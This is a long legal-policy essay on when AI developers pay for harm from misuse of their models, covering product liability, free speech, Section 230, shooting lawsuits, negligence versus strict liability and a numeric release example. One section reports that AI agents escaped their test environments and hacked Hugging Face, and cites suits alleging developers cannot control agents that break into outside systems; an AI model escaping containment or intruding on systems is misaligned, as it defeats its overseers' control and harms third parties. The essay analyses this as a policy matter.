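Under product liability, a manufacturer must sometimes pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so victims do not always have to prove carelessness. But Ramakrishnan finds that, as of 2026, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, ordinary negligence applies, and victims have to prove carelessness.

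The dispute is partly about whether the alleged defect lies in a product's design or in the ideas it conveys. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the publisher of an encyclopedia by mushroom hunters who had relied on it and become seriously ill, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its artificial characters expressed. That distinction may be hard to apply to a chatbot that explains how to load a gun, because the complaint is about its words, but a filter to block them would be part of its design.

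Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*) and the Senate Judiciary Committee (*Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*).

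Product liability might help victims of misuse less than it helps users whom a chatbot has hurt. An important test for a defect is whether the product is less safe than consumers expect, and a criminal who buys access to a model may get what he expected. Ramakrishnan also notes that product liability often doesn't apply when nobody sells the model, which excludes many open-weight releases.

### Free speech and Section 230

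Developers can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech. A library that lends out a chemistry textbook isn't liable if a reader uses it to build a bomb, and it would be odd if the same facts lost their protection in a chatbot's answer. Liability could also lead developers to make their chatbots refuse innocent questions from students and crime writers.

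But the First Amendment doesn't protect all instructions for crime. In 1997, a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, which no AI developer is likely to concede. However, a chatbot can adapt its advice to one user's target and weapon, which a manual can't do. The judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, so the question remained open.

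Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If someone posts a death threat on a social network, the victim generally can't sue the network as though it had written the threat. A chatbot composes its own answers, so VandeHei and Allen think AI companies probably can't rely on the law. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

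Some cases could still be difficult. If a chatbot with a search tool repeats a web page almost word for word, its developer could argue that the page's author supplied the content. A website that hosts an altered open-weight model uploaded by a stranger might have an even stronger argument.

### Lawsuits over violence

The lawsuits most closely related to misuse concern shootings, including three over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In August 2026, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Another plaintiff is the widow of a man who died in the shooting.

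OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these suits, and its defences closely match the weak points of a misuse claim. It says it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to the legal news service Law360 (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her claims (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). At this stage, a court asks only whether the victims would have a valid claim if their allegations were true, so a ruling for them wouldn't be a finding that ChatGPT caused the shooting.

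A larger group of lawsuits concerns the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight victims and injured 27 people in February 2026. Dupré reported 30 new suits over the shooting in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew from the chief suspect's use of ChatGPT that she was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to tell the authorities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

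If they can prove that, they will have a stronger case on foreseeability than victims who can show only that OpenAI should have expected some user to commit a shooting. They would still need to show that OpenAI had a duty to act. The best-known precedent in California, where these suits are pending, is a 1976 decision that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens to harm. OpenAI is not a psychotherapist, but it can read conversations in which users describe their plans.

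In early December, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the suspect's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The order isn't a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong, but it gives the plaintiffs evidence that people harmed by the misuse of an open-weight model would almost never have.

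Other cases are harder to classify as misuse. In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman's estate, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusion that she was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. She was a third party, but he apparently didn't set out to use ChatGPT for a crime. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and avoid punishment.

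None of these lawsuits has led to a reported payment.

### Florida's lawsuit

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. In an 83-page complaint, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for contributing to mass shootings, so the case covers harm to both users and third parties. Stan reports that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and that the penalties could total billions of dollars.

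The case has not led to any payment, and has mostly been about which court should hear it. OpenAI wanted to keep it away from a state jury, but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

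A state can sometimes avoid the problems that defeat individual victims' lawsuits. Florida is relying partly on consumer-protection law, which generally allows penalties for deceiving the public even if the state can't connect the deception to a particular shooting. But the penalties would normally go to the state, so they would raise λ without compensating the victims.

### The Character.AI settlements

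The clearest evidence that developers will pay comes from cases about harm to users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. In 2025, a Florida judge refused to dismiss the case, so it could move towards trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, as Ramakrishnan notes. The companies didn't announce how much they would pay.

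A settlement isn't a finding of liability, and it gives other victims no higher court's ruling to rely on. These families' cases also didn't involve a chatbot user who committed a crime against someone else. The same is true of the lawsuit that two parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, so a win for them would be little evidence that someone shot or robbed by a ChatGPT user could also win.

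### When the developer's own agents do the damage

Other lawsuits concern attacks that no criminal user ordered. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company knew the agents were out of control and failed to restrain them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

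On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies' agents have broken into outside systems and that the companies have no reliable way to control them. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also accuses the companies of spreading bioweapons and cyberattacks, which is closer to misuse. But the suit asks for a court order, not damages, so people harmed by criminals would receive no money even if the nonprofits won.

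OpenAI can't blame a hacker for what its own agents did to Hugging Face. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore help victims of misuse only on questions that also arise in their cases, such as whether a developer has a duty to prevent computer intrusions that cause financial loss.

### The senators' proposals

The escaped agents also led to a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agent attacks, which Hawley chaired on September 30, 2026 (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The day before, he had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by October 1.

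Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the senators' push as covering misuse by makers and users of AI, although the hearing was mainly about agents that act on their own. Victims of misuse might find recklessness hard to prove, because it usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, while negligence requires only carelessness. But even a federal claim that requires recklessness could be an improvement for some victims. One of Hawley's examples was an attack that shuts down a bank and leaves its customers unable to get their money, and ordinary negligence law would often give those customers nothing.

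Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing tort law was flexible enough to apply to AI. He was less confident about criminal law, because hacking offences can require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. The White House had taken a gentler approach the day before, when AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Victims presumably could not enforce those commitments in court.

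Other proposals would deal with misuse more directly. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators were also discussing a federal duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). If the commerce secretary alone could enforce that duty, it might make developers more careful without giving victims a new way to recover their losses.

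### What present law does to λ

Lawsuits over scams probably add almost nothing to λ. The victim may never learn which model the criminal used, and even if she does, the developer probably had no duty to protect her from financial loss. Victims of intrusions have a slightly better chance if someone gets hurt or the developer ignored clear warnings. λ is probably highest for violence that a user planned on a hosted chatbot, because the injuries are physical and the conversations may survive as evidence. It is probably lowest for attacks with altered open-weight models.

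If most of the harm from misuse is financial, λ from lawsuits is therefore probably well below the 0.1 in the earlier illustration. This is a guess, because courts have decided so little, and one large verdict could change what every developer expects to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of long litigation can influence companies before any judgment. OpenAI, for example, must pay lawyers to fight more than 50 suits even if it wins them all. But they also note that a final judgment can take years or decades, and that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider an enormous bill unfair.

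Suppose the law changed so much in victims' favor that one in four recovered all of their losses, however the developer released its model. If victims' losses were similar in size, λ would be 0.25. After paying for harm, the developer in the running example would expect to make 250 from basic release, 240 from safeguarded release and 225 from early access. It would still choose basic release, and victims would still bear 150 of the 200 in expected harm. Safeguarded release would become more profitable than basic release only if more than one victim in three recovered in full.

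## Negligence or strict liability

When reasonable safeguards fail, the victim bears the loss under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability. The choice of rule can also affect when developers release a model and to whom.

### Care and activity

The legal economist Steven Shavell distinguishes between care, or how safely someone does something, and activity, or how much they do it, if at all. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Suppose the scenery is worth $5 to him, and the extra miles add $6 of expected harm to pedestrians however well he drives. If he hits someone, the court will ask whether he was speeding, but hardly any judge would let a jury decide whether the scenery was worth the risk. He therefore takes the long route under negligence, but strict liability would lead him to take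 the short one because he would expect to pay the $6.

More generally, let *n* be the number of trips he makes, *B*(*n*) their total value to him, *x* the cost of care per trip, and *h*(*x*) the expected harm per trip, which falls as he takes more care. The best outcome for society maximises

*B*(*n*) − *n*[*x* + *h*(*x*)]

Under strict liability, the driver maximises the same thing, because he pays for *h*(*x*). Under negligence, he takes the care that courts require and pays nothing for the harm that remains, so he maximises *B*(*n*) − *nx*. If the courts have set the right standard, he drives carefully enough but too often.

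Filters and account monitoring are clearly forms of care. Releasing a model now instead of in six months, or to everyone instead of to a few security teams, looks more like a choice of activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts not to review such choices, just as they don't ask whether a driver who hit someone really needed an SUV. He imagines that a developer does all the standard testing, but someone gets around the safeguards and runs a massive internet scam. He thinks the developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

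In the running example, suppose that every victim who is entitled to damages receives them. If courts require strong safeguards, a developer that chooses basic release is liable for all 200 of the harm, because each victim can show a 60% chance that the safeguards would have protected her. A developer with strong safeguards pays nothing, unless courts require early access too. After damages, the developer makes:

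| Release | Negligence, safeguards required | Negligence, early access also required | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Safeguarded | 260 | 180 | 180 |
| Early access | 230 | 230 | 210 |
| Developer's choice | Safeguarded | Early access | Early access |

If courts applying negligence require only the safeguards, third parties bear 80 of harm and society ends up 30 worse off than under strict liability. If courts also require early access, both rules lead to the same release, but third parties still bear the remaining 20 of harm under negligence.

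Few victims would actually recover anything. Under strict liability, early access is worthwhile for a developer only if more than half of the harm leads to damages. Under negligence, that threshold falls to three-eighths if courts treat early access as part of reasonable care. A developer that meets the standard then owes no damages, whereas under strict liability early access only cuts its bill from 80 to 20. Negligence can therefore be the stronger incentive at a given rate of recovery, but the rate would probably be lower under negligence because victims also have to prove that the developer was careless.

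### Weil's case for strict liability

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates the externality with a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. That bet is good for the company but terrible for everyone else. He wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world.

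Weil then argues that reasonable care can leave too much risk, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe. A developer could use the best available safeguards on a model that can help shut down a city's power grid, and criminals might still get past them. He thinks the responsible choice may then be to wait, perhaps six months, until better tools exist. A developer that is liable only for neglecting established precautions has little financial reason to wait.

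One premise of *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is that developers know more than judges or regulators about how to reduce the danger from their models. Weil argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, because they save money whenever they prevent harm, while negligence mostly rewards them for adopting precautions that already work.

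A tax on AI could also make developers pay, but Weil considers it a poor fit. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage and it is almost impossible to trace a flood to one company's emissions. Two AI models of the same size, however, may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Weil also expects victims to be able to trace much of the harm to particular systems, so lawsuits can make the developers of the dangerous ones pay.

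Finally, Weil points out that American law already has strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. If rubble from a dynamite blast hits someone, or a pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the blaster or owner must pay even if he took every reasonable precaution. Under the American Law Institute's latest summary of the rule, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant, foreseeable risk even when people do it carefully. Weil thinks training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, and expects courts to argue about the risk. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he concedes that judges would find it strange to treat any software development as abnormally dangerous and probably won't do so by default.

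Legislators could declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would do this. It would cover misuse, because victims wouldn't have to show that the model acted without human control. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence.

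But the bill applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Korean bank customers would probably get nothing under it. If attacks on that scale made up a quarter of the expected harm from each release in the running example, the bill would add at most 0.25 to λ, which alone is too little to move the developer away from basic release.

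Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would go further and make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. That would help the hospital patient whose doctors couldn't see her scans, but not someone who loses her savings to a scam, because her loss isn't a physical injury.

### Would a court question the release itself?

Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a model. He says that releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can count as carelessness in the activity of developing and releasing models, and that courts have condemned comparable decisions. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case, a judge said that people shouldn't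 play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

Juries also receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of the economists' distinction. Ramakrishnan looked for lawsuits over dangerous model behaviour and found none in which the developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

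These examples show that Weil's premise is too strong as a statement of law. But negligence is easier to prove for a drug that nobody should take than for a model that would be safer after a few months' delay, because the model's victim would have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have waited. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given selected users access to powerful models first. As this practice becomes more common, the victim's case should become easier to make, because skipping a usual precaution is evidence of negligence. Weil's argument is more convincing for precautions that no developer has tried yet, because the victim can't point to anyone who took them.

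### Dynamite and the people who sell it

The comparison with blasting works better when a model causes harm on its own than when a criminal uses it. A blaster sets off the explosion himself, so in a misuse case he is more like the criminal, and the developer is more like the company that sold the dynamite. Ramakrishnan finds that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable under this rule. In gun cases, for example, they have said the danger comes from improper use, not from the sale.

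The comparison fits open-weight models much better than hosted ones, because a hosted model runs on the developer's own servers during the attack. This is a problem for supporters of strict liability, since a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it.

Strict liability may also stop applying as dangerous models spread. If dozens of companies build models that can break into computer systems, it will be harder to call the activity uncommon. A legislature could ignore that problem, but would still have to decide which abilities count as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find weaknesses in complex code, and one that can find them only in simple code. These differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause. He argues that courts would therefore end up weighing the risks of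 release against the reasons for it, much as they do under negligence.

Strict liability for every kind of misuse would avoid that problem but create a worse one by making developers pay for harm merely because their models were useful. In one of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model that sends emails efficiently helps a criminal distribute malware. Few people would want the developer to pay in either case.

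### Which claims should reach a jury

Even a negligence rule could make developers too cautious if every weak claim went to trial, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that judges should often dismiss claims about a model's generally useful abilities early. A judge can rule that the developer had no duty to the victim, or that no reasonable jury could find carelessness or causation. Courts already do this in other industries, and have ruled, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers hold a valid driving licence.

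Ramakrishnan would still allow a claim that a developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of danger. By that reasoning, a judge might dismiss the retired teacher's suit over the chatbot that wrote a fraudster's friendly letters, but let a jury hear the hospital patient's case if the developer had ignored a warning about the hacker's account.

Under strict liability, a judge couldn't dismiss a claim on the ground that the developer had been careful, so more claims would proceed. But each trial might be simpler. Weil considers strict liability easier for courts because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. Which rule would cost more to administer depends on how many more victims would sue under strict liability, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

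Legal costs can affect how a developer releases a model even if it wins every case. Suppose it must spend 50 cents defeating claims for every dollar of harm. It would then be indifferent between safeguarded release and early access, since it would make 220 from either. Victims would receive nothing, but the legal fees would have the same effect on the developer's choice as a λ of 1/2.

The venture capital firm a16z raises a similar worry in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm backs startups, which would pay for broader liability, so it has a direct interest in the outcome. It calls litigation a tax on startups' time and argues that large companies could survive a barrage of lawsuits that would bankrupt smaller competitors. It wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to do, unless the developer is clearly at fault, for instance because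 it designed the product for wrongdoing.

The presumption would leave most victims of misuse with a claim against someone they can't find. The concern about small companies is reasonable, but the presumption would also protect the largest developers, which can afford their own legal bills. a16z has a better point about excessive safeguards. A developer trying to prevent almost all misuse might refuse whole categories of questions or force users to choose from fixed prompts, which would make the model much less useful to everyone else.

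Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, raises broader doubts in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He says that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for software developers, and wonders whether a system that can do so many kinds of intellectual work can even be released negligently. He also complains of "casino dynamics" in which only the luckiest win large sums. He would prefer that businesses and AI companies divide the risk through contracts negotiated by AI systems, and that developers receive protection from tort claims in return.

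A commenter on Ball's proposal objected that an injured third party has no contract with anyone. The proposal allows contracts that compensate third parties, but neither the developer nor its customer has much reason to include such a term unless the law requires it. If it did, lawmakers would have to decide how much protection third parties deserve, which is a large part of what tort law does now.

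Courts may be more capable than Ball fears. Abraham and Sharkey say in *Untangling AI Liability* that the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems has completely stumped some legal scholars. But Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge car makers by their policies, release decisions and fatality rates, and can decide whether a driver was careless without understanding his brain. A jury could likewise look at how often a model helped with dangerous requests in tests, and how quickly the developer closed suspicious accounts.

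Strict liability can tolerate fairly large errors in damages, but negligence works only if courts get the standard of care roughly right. In the running example, a developer under strict liability still chooses early access if courts award victims only 60% of their losses. Under negligence, the developer goes back to basic release if a court mistakenly accepts basic protections as reasonable.

### Benefits the developer can't charge for

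Strict liability produces the best release in the running example because the example leaves out benefits that the developer can't charge for. A volunteer may use a model to repair software that millions of people rely on, and a customer may pay $20 for something worth $200 to her. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm while they collect only some of the benefits. He thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their supply for this reason.

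Suppose early access delays the general release, and the delay costs users 50 in benefits that the developer could not have charged for. Early access is now worth 160 to society, while safeguarded release is still worth 180. A developer under strict liability ignores the users' loss, compares 210 with 180, and chooses early access. Under a negligence rule that requires only the safeguards, the developer chooses safeguarded release, which is better for society. A well-informed court would not require early access as well, because it would prevent 60 of harm but cost the developer 30 and users 50. In this example, strict liability leads to the worse choice whenever the delay costs users more than 30.

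The same problem arises with a model's individual answers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the model refuse to answer worried parents too.

In reply to this objection, Weil argues that the government should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. Ramakrishnan reports that Shavell also favours combining strict liability with subsidies. In the example, a subsidy of 50 for prompt general release would lead the developer to choose safeguarded release, because it would make 230 from that and 210 from early access.

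A subsidy of 50 for releasing the model in any form would not change the developer's choice, because it would add the same amount to all three options. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about subsidies for AI in general: a heavily subsidized developer would still make its model refuse a useful request that exposed the developer to liability. The subsidy has to target the specific thing liability discourages. To set it correctly, officials would need to know how much users lose from the delay, and a court with that information could have set the right standard of care in the first place.

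Weil is less committed to strict liability for misuse than his comparison with tigers suggests. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he says that the abilities that help criminals are often the ones that help everyone else, so a developer may be unable to reduce the danger without losing much of the benefit. He would therefore apply strict liability only if the risks to outsiders are larger than the benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Otherwise, victims would have to show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

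This brings him much closer to Ramakrishnan, but the test can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the 50 is the only benefit of safeguarded release that the developer can't capture. Because this is less than the 80 of harm, strict liability would apply, and the developer would choose early access even though safeguarded release is better. Weil's test compares total risks with total benefits, but the right choice depends on how much harm the extra precaution would prevent and how much benefit would be lost.

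### What the attacker could have done anyway

The running example counts only harm that would not have happened without the release. That harm is hard to measure in a lawsuit. Police may be able to show that a hacker used a certain model, but not how far he would have got with another one, or with a search engine and more time.

If courts ignored the other models criminals could use, strict liability could make a developer pay for far more harm than its release added. Suppose that, whichever release the developer chooses, criminals also use its model to do 220 of harm that they would otherwise have done with a competitor's model. Even with early access, the developer would owe 240 and earn only 230. It would keep the model to itself, and society would lose a release worth 210.

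It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and hold developers responsible for too little. If any one of the models used against the Korean banks would have been enough on its own, each developer could argue that its model made no difference, and perhaps none would pay. Similarly, a developer that expects competitors to release equally capable models in six months could argue that it is responsible only for the harm done before then. But early access may be most valuable to criminals during those months, when they have no comparable tool.

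Weil suggests looking for the step that made the world riskier. A company contributes little to the risk by supplying a component that anyone could have supplied, and much more by supplying a model with an ability that no other available model has. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between, for example, a model's developer and the people who built ARTEX, but a court would need evidence of what other models could do at the time.

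The Future of Life Institute's bill would instead let victims collect all their damages from any frontier developer that helped create the model. The developers could then split the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm. This would help when one company has retrained another's model, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether the criminal could have used an unrelated model instead.

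Under negligence, judges sometimes relax the rules on causation for victims who have strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan describes a 1962 case in which a ship's captain decided not to search for a crew member who had fallen overboard and had last been seen at least five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered the defendant to pay full damages. Judges might be similarly lenient toward a victim who showed that a developer had ignored obvious warnings. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might become stricter about causation if victims no longer had to prove carelessness, and might dismiss some cases that would have succeeded under negligence.

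Because victims must prove causation, a developer can sometimes reduce its liability by choosing a riskier, open-weight release, which leaves them less evidence of which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule at least counteracts this incentive, because a jury could find the open release itself careless.

Suppose that in the running example the basic release is open-weight and still earns 300, but only a tenth of its victims can prove which model the attacker used. The developer would expect to pay 20 under either rule and keep 280. The best hosted release makes 260 under negligence, and 218 under strict liability if victims of a hosted model recover 60% of their losses. Negligence therefore narrows the open release's advantage from 62 to 20, but the developer still chooses it unless more than a fifth of the open model's victims can trace the attack to that model.

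## When the user or the developer cannot pay

Courts can't collect money that a defendant doesn't have. A hacker who can break into 100 companies for $5,000 probably couldn't pay for the damage even if the police found him. A developer has much more money, but liability for a large enough attack could bankrupt it too.

### Users who can't pay

The problem is older than AI, because people also hurt strangers with guns, cars and lawnmowers. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when the manufacturer should pay. In their model, identical manufacturers compete for buyers who can see how safe each product is, and the manufacturers can always pay what they owe. Each unit of the product has a probability π of injuring a stranger, which falls if the manufacturer spends more on safety (*x*) or the user takes more care (*y*). An injury does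 damage *d*. Making and using one unit therefore costs society

*x* + *y* + π*d*

If the user can pay *d*, and courts make him pay it, he bears this full cost. He takes enough care, pays extra for a safer product because it reduces what he expects to owe, and buys only if the product is worth its full cost to him. Making the manufacturer liable is then unnecessary.

Suppose instead that the user has only *w*, which is less than *d*. If he alone is liable, his cost per unit is *x* + *y* + π*w*. He can ignore the remaining π(*d* − *w*), so he takes too little care and uses the product too much. Manufacturers spend too little on safety because he won't pay for it.

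Hay and Spier's solution is residual liability, under which the user pays what he can and the manufacturer pays the rest. If a user with $10,000 does $200,000 of damage, the manufacturer owes $190,000. Manufacturers then charge *x* + π(*d* − *w*), which brings the user's total cost back to *x* + *y* + π*d*. They also have a reason to make safer products, because every injury they prevent saves them money. The user is still too careless, since he can never lose more than *w*, but making him pay first gives him some reason to be careful. Hay and Spier prove that no other strict liability rule does better when users are all alike.

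Similar reasoning applies to criminals who have money but rarely get caught. If the police catch a fraudster one time in 50, and he then repays everything from that fraud, he expects to pay for only 2% of the harm he causes.

### Honest customers and attackers

When some users are more dangerous than others, residual liability can drive away the harmless ones and leave the dangerous ones. Hay and Spier illustrate this with a product that costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and value the product at $12.99, while one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If only users are liable and the harmful one can't pay any damages, the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. Under residual liability, manufacturers can't tell the buyers apart, so they spread the $300 over all 100 and charge $13. The harmless buyers won't pay that, and once they leave, the price rises to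 $310, which the harmful buyer will still pay.

This happens because harmful buyers care less about the price than other buyers do. If harmful buyers were the first to stop buying when the price rose, residual liability would always be better than making only users liable.

The example also counts the harmful buyer's own gain as a benefit to society. That makes sense for a careless driver but not for a thief, and Hay and Spier acknowledge that how to treat a criminal's gains is debatable. Without those gains, residual liability is slightly better for society. If only users are liable, the harmless buyers gain a total of $296.01 while victims lose $300. Under residual liability, the harmless buyers gain nothing, but the manufacturer compensates the victims in full.

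AI customers who intend harm are probably less sensitive to price than other customers. A hacker who pays $50 for a model to help break into a company would hardly be put off by a price of $60, while a student who uses a chatbot for homework might cancel. But the extra charge may be small. If the developer in the running example had 10 million subscribers, the $200 million of expected harm from basic release would come to $20 each. With early access, the remaining $20 million would come to $2 each, and few people would cancel over that.

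Developers can also often tell honest customers from criminals. Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't control how people use a product after buying it, which is true of a gun maker. The developer of a hosted model can check a customer's identity before allowing security work, ask for a deposit, or close a suspicious account, so honest customers don't have to pay for all the harm that criminals cause. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this, and if it gives the model away, it has no price to raise either.

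Residual liability can distort safety as well as price. Suppose that some users can pay for the harm they do, others can't, and manufacturers don't know which are which. The price of an ordinary product then includes a charge for harm that penniless users will leave unpaid. Users with money would have to pay that charge as well as damages for any harm they did themselves. Manufacturers can attract them with an extremely safe product that penniless users don't think is worth the money. Its price includes no such charge, because all its buyers can pay their own damages. Users with money therefore buy more safety than is worthwhile. For example, a law firm might choose a chatbot so restricted that it won't discuss crime.

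This is probably a minor problem for AI. Hay and Spier find that if enough users cannot pay, residual liability is still better than making only users liable. Hardly any individual subscriber could pay for the harm from shutting down a hospital. Large companies could, but a developer can usually recognise them from their contracts and accounts.

Deciding which supplier should pay the remainder is harder. Hay and Spier mention Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck. They ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all have been responsible, but don't answer. The attacker in South Korea used ARTEX and at least three models, so a court there would face the same question. It would also have to consider legal costs, which Hay and Spier leave out of their analysis. They think manufacturer liability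 is worthwhile only if users leave enough damage unpaid to justify the cost of the lawsuits. Users who commit cybercrime leave almost all of the damage unpaid.

On balance, residual liability suits hosted models better than it suits guns. But it works only if the developer can pay.

### When the loss is bigger than the company

Shavell formalised this difficulty in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it has, and its shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. Once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it ten times worse doesn't increase what the company expects to pay. If *A* is everything the company has to lose and *L* is a larger loss to victims, λ for that loss is at most *A*/*L*, even if every victim wins in court.

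Suppose that the 200 of expected harm in the running example comes from a single possible disaster. Basic release has a 0.2% chance of leading to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Safeguards cut the chance to 0.08%, and early access cuts it to 0.02%, so the expected harm from each release is the same as before. The developer has $20 billion. Even under strict liability, with perfect courts, λ is only 0.2. In millions of dollars:

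| Release | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer expects to pay | Developer makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.2% | 200 | 40 | 260 |
| Safeguarded | 0.08% | 80 | 16 | 244 |
| Early access | 0.02% | 20 | 4 | 226 |

The developer chooses basic release. It would prefer safeguarded release only if it had more than $33 billion, and early access only if it had more than $50 billion. A negligence rule that required only the safeguards could lead a developer with less money to choose safeguarded release, because it would owe nothing if it installed them. Under that rule, a developer with $20 billion would be indifferent between basic and safeguarded release.

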